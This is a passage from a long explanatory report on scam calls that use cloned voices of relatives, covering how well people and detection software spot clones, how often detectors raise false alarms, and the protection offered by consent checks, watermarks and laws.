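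| *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* | 30 | Clones of four newsreaders, made with the free program TorToise; listeners first heard 15 seconds of each real voice | 63% | 30% |
| Erscoi and Kinnunen | 47 | Strangers' voices from six systems | 8% of running time | 4% of running time |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | Play.ht stock voices | About the same as for real speech | About the same as for synthetic speech |

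The difference between the last two columns matters most, because a listener can flag more clones by becoming more suspicious but will then flag more real people too. Even in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, where listeners did comparatively well, they mistook real voices for AI-generated ones one time in three. A family relying on such judgement would doubt many genuine calls, including some real emergencies.

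### Two forensic examiners

Forensic voice examiners help courts decide whether a suspect is the speaker on a recording by comparing it with a reference recording. Unlike ordinary listeners, they have training, time, software and authentic speech to work with. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested two of the three people who routinely do this work in the Czech Republic.

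The examiners first listened without tools or reference recordings and judged whether each sentence was genuine or synthetic. In the test of Czech clones made with a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, they flagged 63 per cent of the clones and 34 per cent of the genuine sentences as synthetic. The two examiners erred in opposite directions. Examiner A accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 clones, while Examiner B caught all the clones but also flagged 11 of the genuine sentences. They made 46 errors across the Czech test, none with high confidence.

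Training gave the examiners an advantage on some recordings but not others. On wholly synthetic ElevenLabs recordings in English, the examiners scored 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while 82 untrained listeners scored 0.48. Where an older system, YourTTS, had replaced only one sentence of a real recording, the untrained listeners scored 0.90 and the examiners 0.68.

Examiner A then treated the 20 Czech recordings as casework, with a separate genuine recording of each speaker for comparison. The examiner knew that some of the 20 were synthetic and was told to consider that possibility. The software reports a likelihood ratio, where 30 means that the resemblance between two recordings is 30 times more probable if one person made both than if two people did. A ratio below 1 means that the resemblance is more probable if two people made them.

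The four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. All four full clones from YourTTS scored below 1, and the examiner flagged every one. The examiner flagged only two of the four full clones from ElevenLabs. Those two scored 4.6 and 0.002, while the two that weren't flagged scored 32.7 and 14.9, well inside the genuine range.

A good clone can get a high ratio because the calculation allows for only two explanations, that the known speaker made the recording or that another speaker did. Neither is true of a clone, but cloning software aims to reproduce the features that distinguish one speaker from another, so the clone sounds close to the real speaker and the ratio rises. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports a test in which the error rate of forensic software rose from 6 to 20 per cent when the questioned recordings were clones.

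The examiner sometimes flagged a recording on other grounds. One recording with a single synthetic sentence scored 215, but the examiner flagged it because of an audible flaw lasting a few seconds. However, there was no tested rule for how much oddity should outweigh a high ratio. The examiner did not flag the clone that scored 32.7, although its average pitch was 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the reference recording. A real speaker's pitch can also change that much with mood or effort.

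The experiment used only two examiners and a handful of cloned voices, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often. Because it can happen, a family that sends a saved voicemail to an expert cannot treat an opinion that the voice matches their relative's as evidence that the relative spoke. Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether the voices match and whether the recording is synthetic, and leaving the second question open unless the laboratory has tested its detection software on similar recordings.

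### What the laboratory leaves out

Nearly all these listeners knew that some voices were fake, but someone answering the phone at home usually isn't expecting a fake. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers used a fake voice for one of two interviewers in a live conversation. None of the 14 people interviewed hesitated, and all of them gave the interviewers their school ID number. Afterwards, four said that something had seemed off. The real interviewer had told the other ten that the colleague was unwell. The technology was crude by today's standards, so much of the deception's success came from that excuse. A call from a supposed relative also comes with excuses for an odd voice, such as the sobbing that Brightwell heard or the broken nose in Schildhorn's call. Because real victims don't expect a fake, they are probably worse at detecting one than the experiments suggest.

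Panic probably also makes people worse at spotting cloned voices, although nobody has measured this. The closest evidence is on mild distraction, which is very different from fearing for a child. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, listeners who also had to watch for a sequence of numbers on a screen were right 66 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent without the extra task.

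Clones may also convey fear well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*A barrier or a booster?*, 2026) asked 17 Mandarin speakers to name the emotion in short clips. The listeners recognised happiness, sadness and anger more accurately in human voices than in synthetic ones, but for fear the difference was small enough to be chance. There were too few listeners to show that synthetic voices convey fear as well as human ones, and they were not asked to spot the fakes.

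A bad line or a short clip gives the listener less to judge by. Most of the experiments used clean recordings, but a telephone connection can hide small flaws in a clone or make a real voice sound artificial. Listeners in noisy conditions understood clones better than human voices, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026). Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones. Del Mastro heard only a short recording, according to Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026).

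Long familiarity with a voice should help people detect a clone, but the evidence is mixed. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), people detected a professor's cloned voice only 37 per cent of the time on average. Students who had only heard his online lectures detected it 55 per cent of the time, and students who knew him in person 63 per cent. His colleagues, who also knew his voice, managed only 27 per cent, the same as a group of 52 people who mostly didn't know it. The researchers suggested that the students did better because they knew his voice very well and were more motivated. Answers of "rather fake" were given half weight, so the percentages can't be compared directly with a coin toss.

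Other experiments suggest that people judge a clone more strictly when they know the real voice. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of friends. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy than the real recordings, while the friends rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower. In a small pilot, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), listeners gave lower similarity scores to voices they knew than to strangers' voices.

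None of this evidence comes from tests on families, and *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), which used a lecturer and two online personalities, identifies close relatives as a research gap. Parents would presumably judge a voice best from a few minutes of calm conversation and worst from a scream, because few have heard their grown-up child scream over the phone.

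### Listening tips to drop

Several cues that people rely on have failed these tests, and public advice should stop recommending them.

- A flat or robotic voice is not a reliable sign of a clone. Bhatti and colleagues' listeners took monotonous human recordings for machines and let expressive synthetic ones pass.
- Breaths, pauses and "um" do not show that a human is speaking. Bhatti and colleagues wrote the hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, and listeners cited them as proof of humanity in clips that were synthetic. Among Barrington and colleagues' listeners, the least accurate fifth relied on breathing as much as on any other cue.
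- Background noise is no help. Barrington and colleagues' listeners mentioned it 79 times, but it had no measurable effect on their accuracy.
- Real-sounding emotion proves nothing, and in a relative call it is also what stops the listener from thinking.
- "You would know your own child's voice" is the most dangerous of these, since a clone exists to pass that test.

Asking the caller an open question has slightly better support, because people judged unscripted speech more accurately. But that evidence comes from recordings of strangers, not live conversations, and a frightened parent who keeps talking gives the caller more time to apply pressure. The content of the answer is likely to reveal more than the sound of the voice.

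A voice that sounds wrong is still a good reason to hang up and ring the relative, since Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners noticed more than they acted on. The call is worth making even when the voice sounds right.

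## Judging a voice by software, with and without recordings of the real speaker

Someone who rings a relative back does not need to know whether the voice was a clone. A bank or telephone company that handles thousands of calls cannot ring everyone back, so companies sell software that judges the voice instead. The best of this software makes far fewer mistakes than human listeners on clean recordings, but it is less accurate on telephone calls and on voices from cloning systems its developers had no examples of. Because clones are presumably rare among ordinary calls, most of the alerts from even a good detector will be false.

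### How a general detector reaches a verdict

Developers build a general detector by collecting recordings of real people and of synthetic speech, labelling each one, and adjusting the software until it separates the two groups. The best-known sets of such recordings come from ASVspoof, a series of research competitions in detecting fake speech. The 2019 training set has 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 synthetic ones made by six systems. Many recent detectors start from a large model that has already learned the general structure of speech from a huge number of recordings, so they need the labelled examples only to learn the difference between real and fake.

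The trained detector gives each new recording a numerical score. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines a detector in which a high score means that the speech is probably genuine. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags every recording that scores below it. A higher threshold catches more clones but also flags more genuine recordings. The miss rate is the share of clones that the software lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine recordings that it flags.

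Researchers usually combine the miss rate and the false alarm rate into one figure, the equal error rate, which is their shared value at the threshold where they match. An equal error rate of 10 per cent means the detector misses one clone in ten and flags one real speaker in ten as a clone. A detector with a rate of 50 per cent does no better than chance. Zhou and Wang's detector had an equal error rate of 0.21 per cent on test recordings from the 2019 competition.

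An equal error rate depends on a threshold that can be found only by knowing which test recordings are fake. A bank has to set its threshold before it receives the calls it will judge. Zhou and Wang imitated this by keeping the threshold from the 2019 recordings and running the detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of 31,779 real and fake clips of celebrities and politicians taken from the internet. The equal error rate there was 11.2 per cent, but at the 2019 threshold the detector missed 0.3 per cent of the fakes and flagged 78.7 per cent of the genuine clips. Genuine speech from the internet scored lower than genuine speech recorded for research, and most of it fell below the threshold.

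Moving the threshold could help, but an operator without labelled calls does not know where to put it. Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections that need no labels. Three of them only rescale the scores, which cannot change the equal error rate, because the recordings stay in the same order from most to least genuine and a threshold can still divide them in the same ways. But one of these three cut the false alarm rate from 78.7 to 47.3 per cent by putting the threshold in a better place. On another collection, in which 96 per cent of the clips were fake, the same correction made the detector accept everything, because the correction assumes roughly equal numbers of real and fake voices. Most voices in ordinary telephone traffic are real, so the assumption would presumably fail there too.

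### Unfamiliar clones and telephone lines

A detector learns the traces left by the cloning systems in its training set, along with anything else that distinguishes real speech from synthetic. In the 2019 recordings, for instance, the silences probably helped some detectors. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) points out that the synthetic speech in that set came from systems built in 2018 or earlier. A detector trained only on that set has had no examples from the newer systems that fraudsters can use today.

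In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on 24,529 clips of 180 public figures, gathered from seven social media platforms in 14 languages. Nine of the 11 had equal error rates below 8 per cent on the 2019 test, but all 11 had rates between 40 and 50 per cent on the social media clips. One rose from 0.15 per cent to 49.4. The researchers labelled some clips as fake because the words were plainly out of character for the speaker, so a few labels may be wrong, but that would not raise a nearly perfect detector's error rate to the level of guessing. Newer training data helped only in part. When Li and colleagues trained one design on eight different collections in turn, the best version still had an equal error rate of 28 per cent.

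A telephone line also makes detection harder because it removes some of the evidence. A traditional call carries only the frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and a codec, the software that compresses speech for transmission, then discards more. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built a simple detector from 36 measurements of the voice. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5 to 23.5 per cent when the test recordings had passed through codecs missing from its training. The rate for a version that used only the four most robust measurements rose less, from 17.0 to 22.9 per cent, but ended almost as high.

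Internet calling apps also change the sound by suppressing noise and cancelling echoes. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and kept each clip as it was before and after transmission. A detector trained on the clean copies had an equal error rate of 5.4 per cent on clean speech and 13.8 per cent on transmitted speech. Training on the matched pairs lowered the rate on transmitted speech to 6.8 per cent. Detectors trained on eight existing public collections had rates between 34 and 49 per cent on the same transmitted clips.

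*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) reports the test closest to a real fraud. In it, 80 participants around the world rang call-centre agents and acted out legitimate and fraudulent calls, using ten different speech generators for the fraudulent ones. With the false alarm rate held at 1 per cent, the researchers' preferred detector caught between 76 and 88 per cent of the synthetic voices, depending on how the sound entered the call. These figures are averages over verdicts made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. Training data mattered more than model size. A small detector trained on recordings that included real telephone transmission did better than detectors about 90 times larger trained without such recordings.

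The Microsoft result is good evidence that software can detect clones over the phone, though a bank could not expect quite the same figures. The researchers appear to have set the 1 per cent threshold on the test calls themselves, an advantage the software did not have in Zhou and Wang's experiment. The participants were also imitating calls to a bank, so the test did not cover distressed speech, such as a daughter sobbing to her mother.

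### Where commercial detectors stood in late 2026

Companies that sell detectors typically advertise accuracy of about 99 per cent, but each chooses its own test set and threshold, according to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*. In May 2026 Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, began testing detectors on a common set of 4,524 English clips averaging 4.8 seconds. Half the clips are genuine and half come from about 25 speech-generation and voice-cloning systems. Podonos keeps the answers secret and scores every detector at the threshold its maker ships it with. Two of eight detectors were right more than 95 per cent of the time in May, and 13 of 28 were by 29 October.

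Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for the vendor in first place, published the full October results. Some of them are below.

| Detector | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips missed | Clips refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Hiya | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 0% |
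| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 17.2% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (free to download) | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| LCNN-LFCC (free to download) | 100% | 0.0% | 0% |

Neural Defend's detector made three errors in the whole test. Some others sold to businesses would be of little use on a telephone line, because they miss almost a third of clones or flag more than half of real speakers as clones. Reality Defender's software gave no verdict on any clip shorter than 1.5 seconds. Such refusals also matter when a caller poses as a relative, because the call may contain only a few seconds of the supposed relative's voice.

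Free detectors are mostly no help. In its June report, *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Podonos tested 11 that anyone can download, and nine were right between 48 and 63 per cent of the time, on a test where guessing would score 50. Those of the nine trained on newer research collections did no better than the older ones. A family that runs a suspicious voicemail through free software should therefore give the answer almost no weight. One exception was Pella Research's pellav2, which scored 95.8 per cent.

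The top scores would probably be lower on real calls. All the genuine clips come from three public collections of people reading aloud, which vendors are free to use in training, and a relative calling in distress would sound different. Podonos has made two versions of the test that imitate telephone lines but had published no results from them by October. Vendors run their own software on the clips and see the score before deciding whether to publish it, so poor results may go unpublished. An older test used fakes that had circulated in 2024, and the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89 per cent of the time, according to the summary in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026).

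Someone judging a bank's detector can therefore ask for four figures instead of one accuracy rate:

- the false alarm rate on the bank's own calls, at the threshold it actually uses
- the share of clones caught on telephone audio, including clones from systems released in the past few months
- the number of seconds of speech the software needs
- the share of calls on which it gives no verdict

### A million calls and a hundred clones

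Even with good answers to those questions, most of a detector's alerts can be wrong if cloned voices are rare. Nobody knows how common they are, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 calls use a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of clones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine calls. It would raise 90 true alerts and 19,998 false ones (2 per cent of 999,900), so fewer than 1 in 200 alerts would be right.

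The same arithmetic works for error rates from actual experiments, if one assumes (generously) that they would hold on ordinary calls.

| Error rates taken from | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative detector | 90 | 19,998 | 1 in 223 |
| Human listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues | 61 | 329,967 | 1 in 5,410 |
| Delgado and colleagues' role-played calls, higher catch rate | 88 | 9,999 | 1 in 115 |
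| Neural Defend on Podonos' clean clips | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

A detector that caught 90 per cent of the clones would have to flag no more than about 1 genuine call in 11,000 for half of its alerts to be right. Podonos' test has only 2,262 genuine clips, too few to confirm a rate that low even if a detector flagged none of them.

A person who takes five calls a day would get about 36 false alerts a year from the illustrative detector, and a call from a cloned voice about once every five and a half years. Most people would have stopped paying attention to the alerts by then.

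The detector becomes much more useful if something else narrows down the calls first. If 10,000 of the million calls include an unexpected demand for money, and all 100 clones are among them, using the software only on those calls raises 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, so nearly a third of its alerts are right. A bank therefore has reason to check the voice after a customer asks for an unusual transfer, and to respond to an alert with another check rather than a refusal. A call that raises no alert may still be fraudulent, because ten of the clones pass undetected, as do nearly all live actors like those in the Montreal gang.

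### Detectors on ordinary telephones

Telephone companies and phone makers have begun to offer some of this protection to the public. In 2025 the South Korean mobile operator LG Uplus announced Anti-DeepVoice, a feature that runs on the customer's phone and warns when the other voice appears to be synthetic. That year its competitor KT added synthetic-voice detection to a service that also looks for phrases fraudsters use and compares callers' voices with recordings of known fraudsters. The customer does not have to supply any recordings for that comparison.

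Google's Scam Detection, for its Pixel phones, looks for patterns typical of fraud in the conversation, not the voice, such as a caller who claims to be from a bank and urges the customer to move money at once. It might therefore catch a live actor as well as a clone. But Google said in 2025 that the feature never runs on calls from people in the user's contacts, so a scammer who forges a contact's number could avoid the check. Two of the three news reports on Sharon Brightwell's case describe a forged number.

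Independent evidence on these products is thin. LG Uplus, KT and Google are not among the 28 entries on Podonos' October leaderboard, which tests detection on files, not on phones. Each company picks the test behind its own accuracy figures, a weakness Podonos also identified in other vendors' figures. Hiya, which sells caller identification, did well on the leaderboard, but on clean clips. Until someone tests the phones themselves with real and synthetic calls and publishes the errors, users have good reason to hang up and call back after an alert, but the lack of an alert is no reason to relax.

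### Detectors built for one person

A speaker-specific detector avoids some false alarms because it needs to run only when a caller claims to be the person it protects. It can also depend less on examples of fakes, because it learns how one person normally talks and looks for departures from that, rather than learning what cloning systems do wrong.

The approach began with video of politicians. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, studied Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. For each ten-second clip, software measured 20 features of the face and head, such as a raised eyebrow or a tilt of the head, and calculated how strongly each of the 190 possible pairs moved together. A model learned each politician's usual range for these 190 numbers and flagged clips outside it. Fake videos tend to fall outside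 that range because an impersonator controls the expressions or because software moves the mouth separately from the rest of the face. Biometric Update's *Researchers develop “soft biometrics” from facial expressions to detect deepfakes* gave the accuracy as 92 to 96 per cent.

The method did not use the voice, and it needed from 2.2 hours of usable video (for Warren) to 12.5 hours (for Obama). Later work of the same kind added gestures and then vocal habits, but still relied on hours of video. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) gives the easy supply of such video as one reason for using the approach on him. It also notes that people's mannerisms change with the occasion, so a model built from formal speeches may not fit an unscripted interview. A birthday video and a sobbing call from a police station differ even more.

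*Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) uses the voice alone and treats a recording as suspect if it does not sound enough like the supposed speaker. *Training-Free Deepfake Voice Recognition by Leveraging Large-Scale Pre-Trained Models* (Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2024) uses large audio models that other teams had built for general purposes. The software compares the suspect clip with every reference recording of the speaker and keeps only the closest match, since a genuine clip needs to resemble just one of the ways the person talks.

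The best of these models, BEATs, had an equal error rate of 1.6 per cent on the In-the-Wild clips, compared with 43 to 53 per cent for five general detectors trained on the 2019 data. The researchers had an average of 240 reference clips per speaker. With only five clips, or about 20 seconds of speech, BEATs still scored a genuine recording higher than a fake one in more than nine out of ten random pairings. The next best model needed about 100 clips to do as well.

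The method needs only twenty seconds of reference audio, but the result may not carry over to a call from a relative in 2026. The In-the-Wild researchers cut their clips from longer recordings, so a genuine test clip and its closest reference may come from the same speech in the same room, which makes them easy to match. The fakes are also several years old. The method works only as long as clones resemble their targets less than a second real recording does. In Clark and colleagues' measurements, speaker verification software already scored clones higher than the real speaker on studio-quality speech. Three ordinary speaker verification tools also did poorly in the 2024 experiment, with equal error rates of 24 to 27 per cent on In-the-Wild, so BEATs evidently captures something that they do not.

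### Comparing speech sound by sound

The sound-by-sound method of Salvi and colleagues cuts the suspect recording into phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words, and describes each one with 768 numbers. It then finds the most similar example of the same phoneme in the reference recordings, measures the distance between the two, and averages the distances over the whole clip.

The phoneme method was not clearly more accurate than a whole-clip comparison with the same references. On four collections its equal error rates were between 18 and 27 per cent, against 7 to 31 per cent for the whole-clip comparison, which did better on two of the four. The phoneme method fell furthest behind on the 2019 competition recordings (26 per cent against 7), where it often had less than a second of speech to analyse. It was less affected by degraded audio. Heavy background noise raised its equal error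 rate by 3.6 percentage points on average, against 9.0 points for the whole-clip comparison, and coding similar to that on many landlines raised it by 0.7 points against 1.7. The method can also indicate which sounds exposed a fake, and a forensic examiner could use this in court. Vowels and plosives (sounds such as p, t and k) were the most revealing.

*Profiling the Voice* replaces the search for the nearest example with a statistical description of how the person makes each sound. The method has five steps:

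1. Software marks where each phoneme begins and ends, and a speech model turns each one into a list of numbers.
2. For each phoneme, the software fits a distribution to the examples in the reference recordings. People make the same sound in several ways, depending on the sounds around it and the emphasis, so the distribution combines up to five bell curves.
3. Phonemes that the speaker makes consistently get more weight, and the 12 most consistent become the main evidence.
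4. Each phoneme in the suspect recording gets a value between 0 and 1 for how well it fits its distribution, and the software takes a weighted average over those of the 12 that occur. If none of them occurs, it uses whatever other phonemes it can.
5. The final score is 80 per cent this average and 20 per cent a measure of how well the voice as a whole fits the speaker.

In step 2, the probability of an example $v$ of a given phoneme is

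$$P(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of bell curves, each curve has its own centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of examples that it accounts for. A clone that makes the sound in a way the real speaker seldom does lands far from all the centres and gets a low probability.

The profile uses only genuine speech, so the researchers expect the method to work against cloning systems that nobody has seen before. But the speech model in the first step had already learned from fakes, so the method still partly depends on them. The researchers made their Chinese test clones with five recent systems.

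The main comparison in *Profiling the Voice* makes the gain over general detectors look larger than it is. Nine existing detectors, most of them general, had equal error rates between 42 and 61 per cent on the Chinese voices, compared with 11 per cent for the new method. The fairer comparison, described above, is between the same underlying detector with and without a profile. Adding the profile roughly halved the equal error rate in both languages (to 7 per cent in English).

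About two-thirds of that gain came from having any recordings of the real speaker, and the phoneme-by-phoneme analysis added the rest. When the researchers kept the reference recordings but profiled the voice only as a whole, the equal error rate fell from 21 to 15 per cent in Chinese and from 14 to just under 10 in English. A simpler tool could give an ordinary person much of the benefit, if somebody built one.

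The remaining error rates are high for everyday use. At an 11 per cent false alarm rate, a mother whose daughter rang once a day would get about 40 false warnings a year.

### How much speech each method needs

| Method | Reference recordings | Result | Could an ordinary person supply them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General detector | None | From almost no errors on clean clips to guessing on unfamiliar ones | Nothing to supply |
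| Agarwal and colleagues, 2019 | 2.2 to 12.5 hours of video | 92–96% accuracy | Seldom; it takes hours of face-on video from a steady camera |
| Pianese and colleagues, 2024 | Useful from 5 clips, about 20 seconds; 240 clips on average in the main test | 1.6% equal error rate in the main test on In-the-Wild | Yes for 5 clips; 240 would take about a quarter of an hour of speech |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | 100 recordings | 18–27% equal error rate | Yes, in one sitting |
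| *Profiling the Voice*, 2026 | 1% of each speaker's clips, about 4 minutes on average in the Chinese set | 11% (Chinese) and 7% (English) equal error rate | Yes, in one sitting |

The amount of speech needed stopped being the main obstacle once the methods moved from video to voice. There is still no service that would use the recordings, since the table lists research methods and the phone products described above do not ask customers for recordings of their relatives. A bank that keeps voiceprints has some reference speech for its customers, but a parent's phone has no equivalent reference for a child's voice.

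The reference recordings would also have to resemble the call. The tests of the four speaker-specific methods in the table did not include live telephone calls, people in distress, or private individuals whose relatives had made the reference recordings at home. Voice messages and ordinary calls, some of them hurried or upset, would probably make a better reference than four minutes of calm reading.

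Making such a set of recordings carries its own risk, because four minutes of clear speech is a better sample for cloning than most fraudsters have. With a method like the one in *Profiling the Voice*, the software needs the recordings only to build the profile, so the family could then delete them or keep them where strangers cannot reach them.

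## Preventing misuse of a voice, for public figures and for everyone else

Keeping recordings away from strangers is the only protection a person can arrange alone before a fraudster calls. It is weak because at least one cloning service accepts a five-second clip, and relatives, schools and employers post videos too. Making a family's social media accounts private is free and removes an easy source, but it doesn't remove copies that strangers have already made.

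Any other protection at this stage requires somebody else to act, whether a company that sells cloning, a platform that hosts videos or a legislature. Several of these protections nominally cover everyone, while others cover only famous people. Two Italian frauds suggest that even famous people get little from them when the fraudster uses a telephone.

### Consent checks at cloning services

In a consent check, a company that sells voice cloning asks for evidence that the real speaker agrees to the cloning. In the weakest version, the user ticks a box. In a stronger version, the speaker reads a sentence aloud live, and software checks that the words are correct and that the voice matches the uploaded sample. The stronger check can work as well for ordinary people as for public figures, because the software only compares the live voice with that sample.

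In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports assessed six companies' voice-cloning products. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of them took no basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. According to NBC Miami, those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked the user to tick a box. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the testers easily got round that. Descript required a specific spoken statement of consent, which was the only check that was somewhat effective, but it and three of the others asked new customers for only a name and an email address.

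Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study had a small sample and relied partly on companies' own reports, and that some companies did not reply. These limits weaken any conclusion about the companies' internal practices, such as monitoring accounts, but they matter less for the main finding, because the testers made the clones themselves.

A later test of one of the six, Speechify, supported the main finding. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, describes using Speechify to clone the voices of a private individual and a public figure. No effective check stopped either attempt. Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read but did not verify that anyone had read it. The cloned and ready-made voices then delivered several known scam scripts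 without triggering a warning, including one in which a panicked grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail. The document is an advocate's case for enforcement and does not present Speechify's side. But its results match what Consumer Reports had found 16 months earlier, and Speechify had not answered Consumer Reports' questions.

The complaint argues that such a check is worse than openly having none, because customers will assume that it works. A consent screen alone does not show whether the software compares the live reading with the uploaded sample, or what happens when they differ, so a person judging a cloning company should ask about both.

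Some companies verify that a voice belongs to the user only for their more elaborate cloning product. ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company's description of its safeguards, mentions technological verification only for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech system, describes a similar division. A professional clone requires a live reading and a voice match, but the report acknowledges that the only safeguard against misuse of an instant clone is the user's statement of consent. This division makes sense for preventing counterfeit audiobooks, but less sense for preventing scam calls that imitate a relative, where a few seconds of crying may be enough and an instant clone would do.

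HeyGen, which makes talking videos, describes a stricter rule in *HeyGen Voice* (2026). It says it requires verified consent from the person whose voice a customer clones, and that this person can have the voice removed at any time. People can request removal only if they know the clone exists.

Consent checks do not bind anyone who runs a downloadable model such as Qwen's. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to Claburn of The Register that this complicates matters, but said it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. Her position is reasonable if many fraudsters prefer a website to installing software. The Dominican gang described earlier bought its telemarketing software and lists of names, so it was used to paying for convenience. Nobody knows how many fraudsters would switch to downloadable models, because police have rarely said which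 cloning tool a fraudster used.

The companies could supply some of the missing evidence. In April 2026 US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to four of them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had detected, and how many of those it had detected only after the clone was made. A low proportion detected that late would be much better evidence that a consent check works than a description of the check.

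### Lists of blocked voices

In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire residents received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary election. ElevenLabs then introduced a list of voices that its customers may not clone. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* says the list covers "prominent public figures". The company's later *An update on our preparation for elections* says it blocks the voices of hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities.

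The early version of the safeguard did not work well. Reporters cloned Biden's voice despite the new policy, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. ElevenLabs says it has expanded the safeguard continuously since. Hassan asked the company what percentage of attempts it now stops in real time, a figure outsiders would need to judge how well the safeguard works.

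A list like this cannot grow to cover everyone. The company needs reference recordings of each person on the list to compare with uploads, and every comparison carries a small chance of a false match. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, a list of 500 names would produce an accidental match for about one honest customer in 20. With a million names, each honest customer would match about 100 strangers. A live consent check needs no list, so it is the better tool for protecting people who are not public figures.

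Blocked-voice lists, like consent checks, don't stop a fraudster who runs a private copy of a downloadable model, because that copy doesn't check voices against a list.

### Watermarks and other marks of origin

A watermark is an inaudible pattern that the generating software adds to synthetic speech and that matching software can detect. It covers anyone whose voice a customer clones, famous or not, but it works only if the developer adds the mark and someone at the other end looks for it.

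*BanglaBox* (2026) describes a Bengali speech system built on a Resemble AI model. The system inherited that model's watermark, which shows that watermarks can spread with little effort. Alania-2's developers have not yet added a watermark. ElevenLabs relies partly on a classifier, public software that checks whether a clip came from its own system. The company also supports C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a media file. That record is lost if a fraudster plays the file over a telephone line, which transmits only the sound.

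Ordinary telephones don't check calls for watermarks, so a watermark would not have warned Brightwell. It could help after a call if the victim had saved a voicemail. A positive result from ElevenLabs' classifier would move a case from the weakest grade of evidence towards the strongest. A match might also lead police to a customer, because ElevenLabs says that everyone who uses its cloning tools must supply contact and payment details. A negative result would mean little, since the fraudster may have used another company's software.

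Downloadable models weaken watermarks less than they weaken consent checks. Anyone running the software can alter it to remove the watermark, but a watermark that is on by default stays in the speech generated by people who don't bother. We can only guess how many fraudsters leave it on.

### Tools that search for a person's likeness

Some platforms search user content for copies of particular people. In October 2025 YouTube began offering members of its partner programme, who earn money from their videos, a tool that looks for AI-made copies of their faces. Creators prove their identity with an official document and a short video, then review the matches and can ask YouTube to remove them. Since 2024 Meta has used facial recognition to find advertisements that misuse public figures' faces.

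Unlike the protections above, these tools work regardless of which software made the fake. They examine the published result, so they can find a video made with a downloadable model as easily as one made with a commercial service. But they were first built for faces, and they can search only what somebody uploads, so they cannot find a phone call impersonating a relative. They also suit people with a public presence to protect, who have a reason to enrol and the time to review matches.

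### Laws on voice and likeness

Legislators have mostly responded to cloning by giving people rights over copies of themselves or by placing duties on platforms. These laws and proposals generally cover everyone, unlike the blocked-voice lists.

| Law or proposal | Status | Whom it covers | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Every individual, including against simulations of the voice | The person copied, or for performers sometimes a record company, by suing |
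| US NO FAKES bill | Senate committee approved it in June 2026; one senator blocked it on the floor in September | Every individual | The person copied, by suing or demanding removal; platforms, once they know |
| Denmark's proposal | The 2025 draft set a start date of 31 March 2026; anyone relying on it should check whether parliament adopted it | Everyone, with separate rules for performers | The person copied, by demanding removal or compensation |
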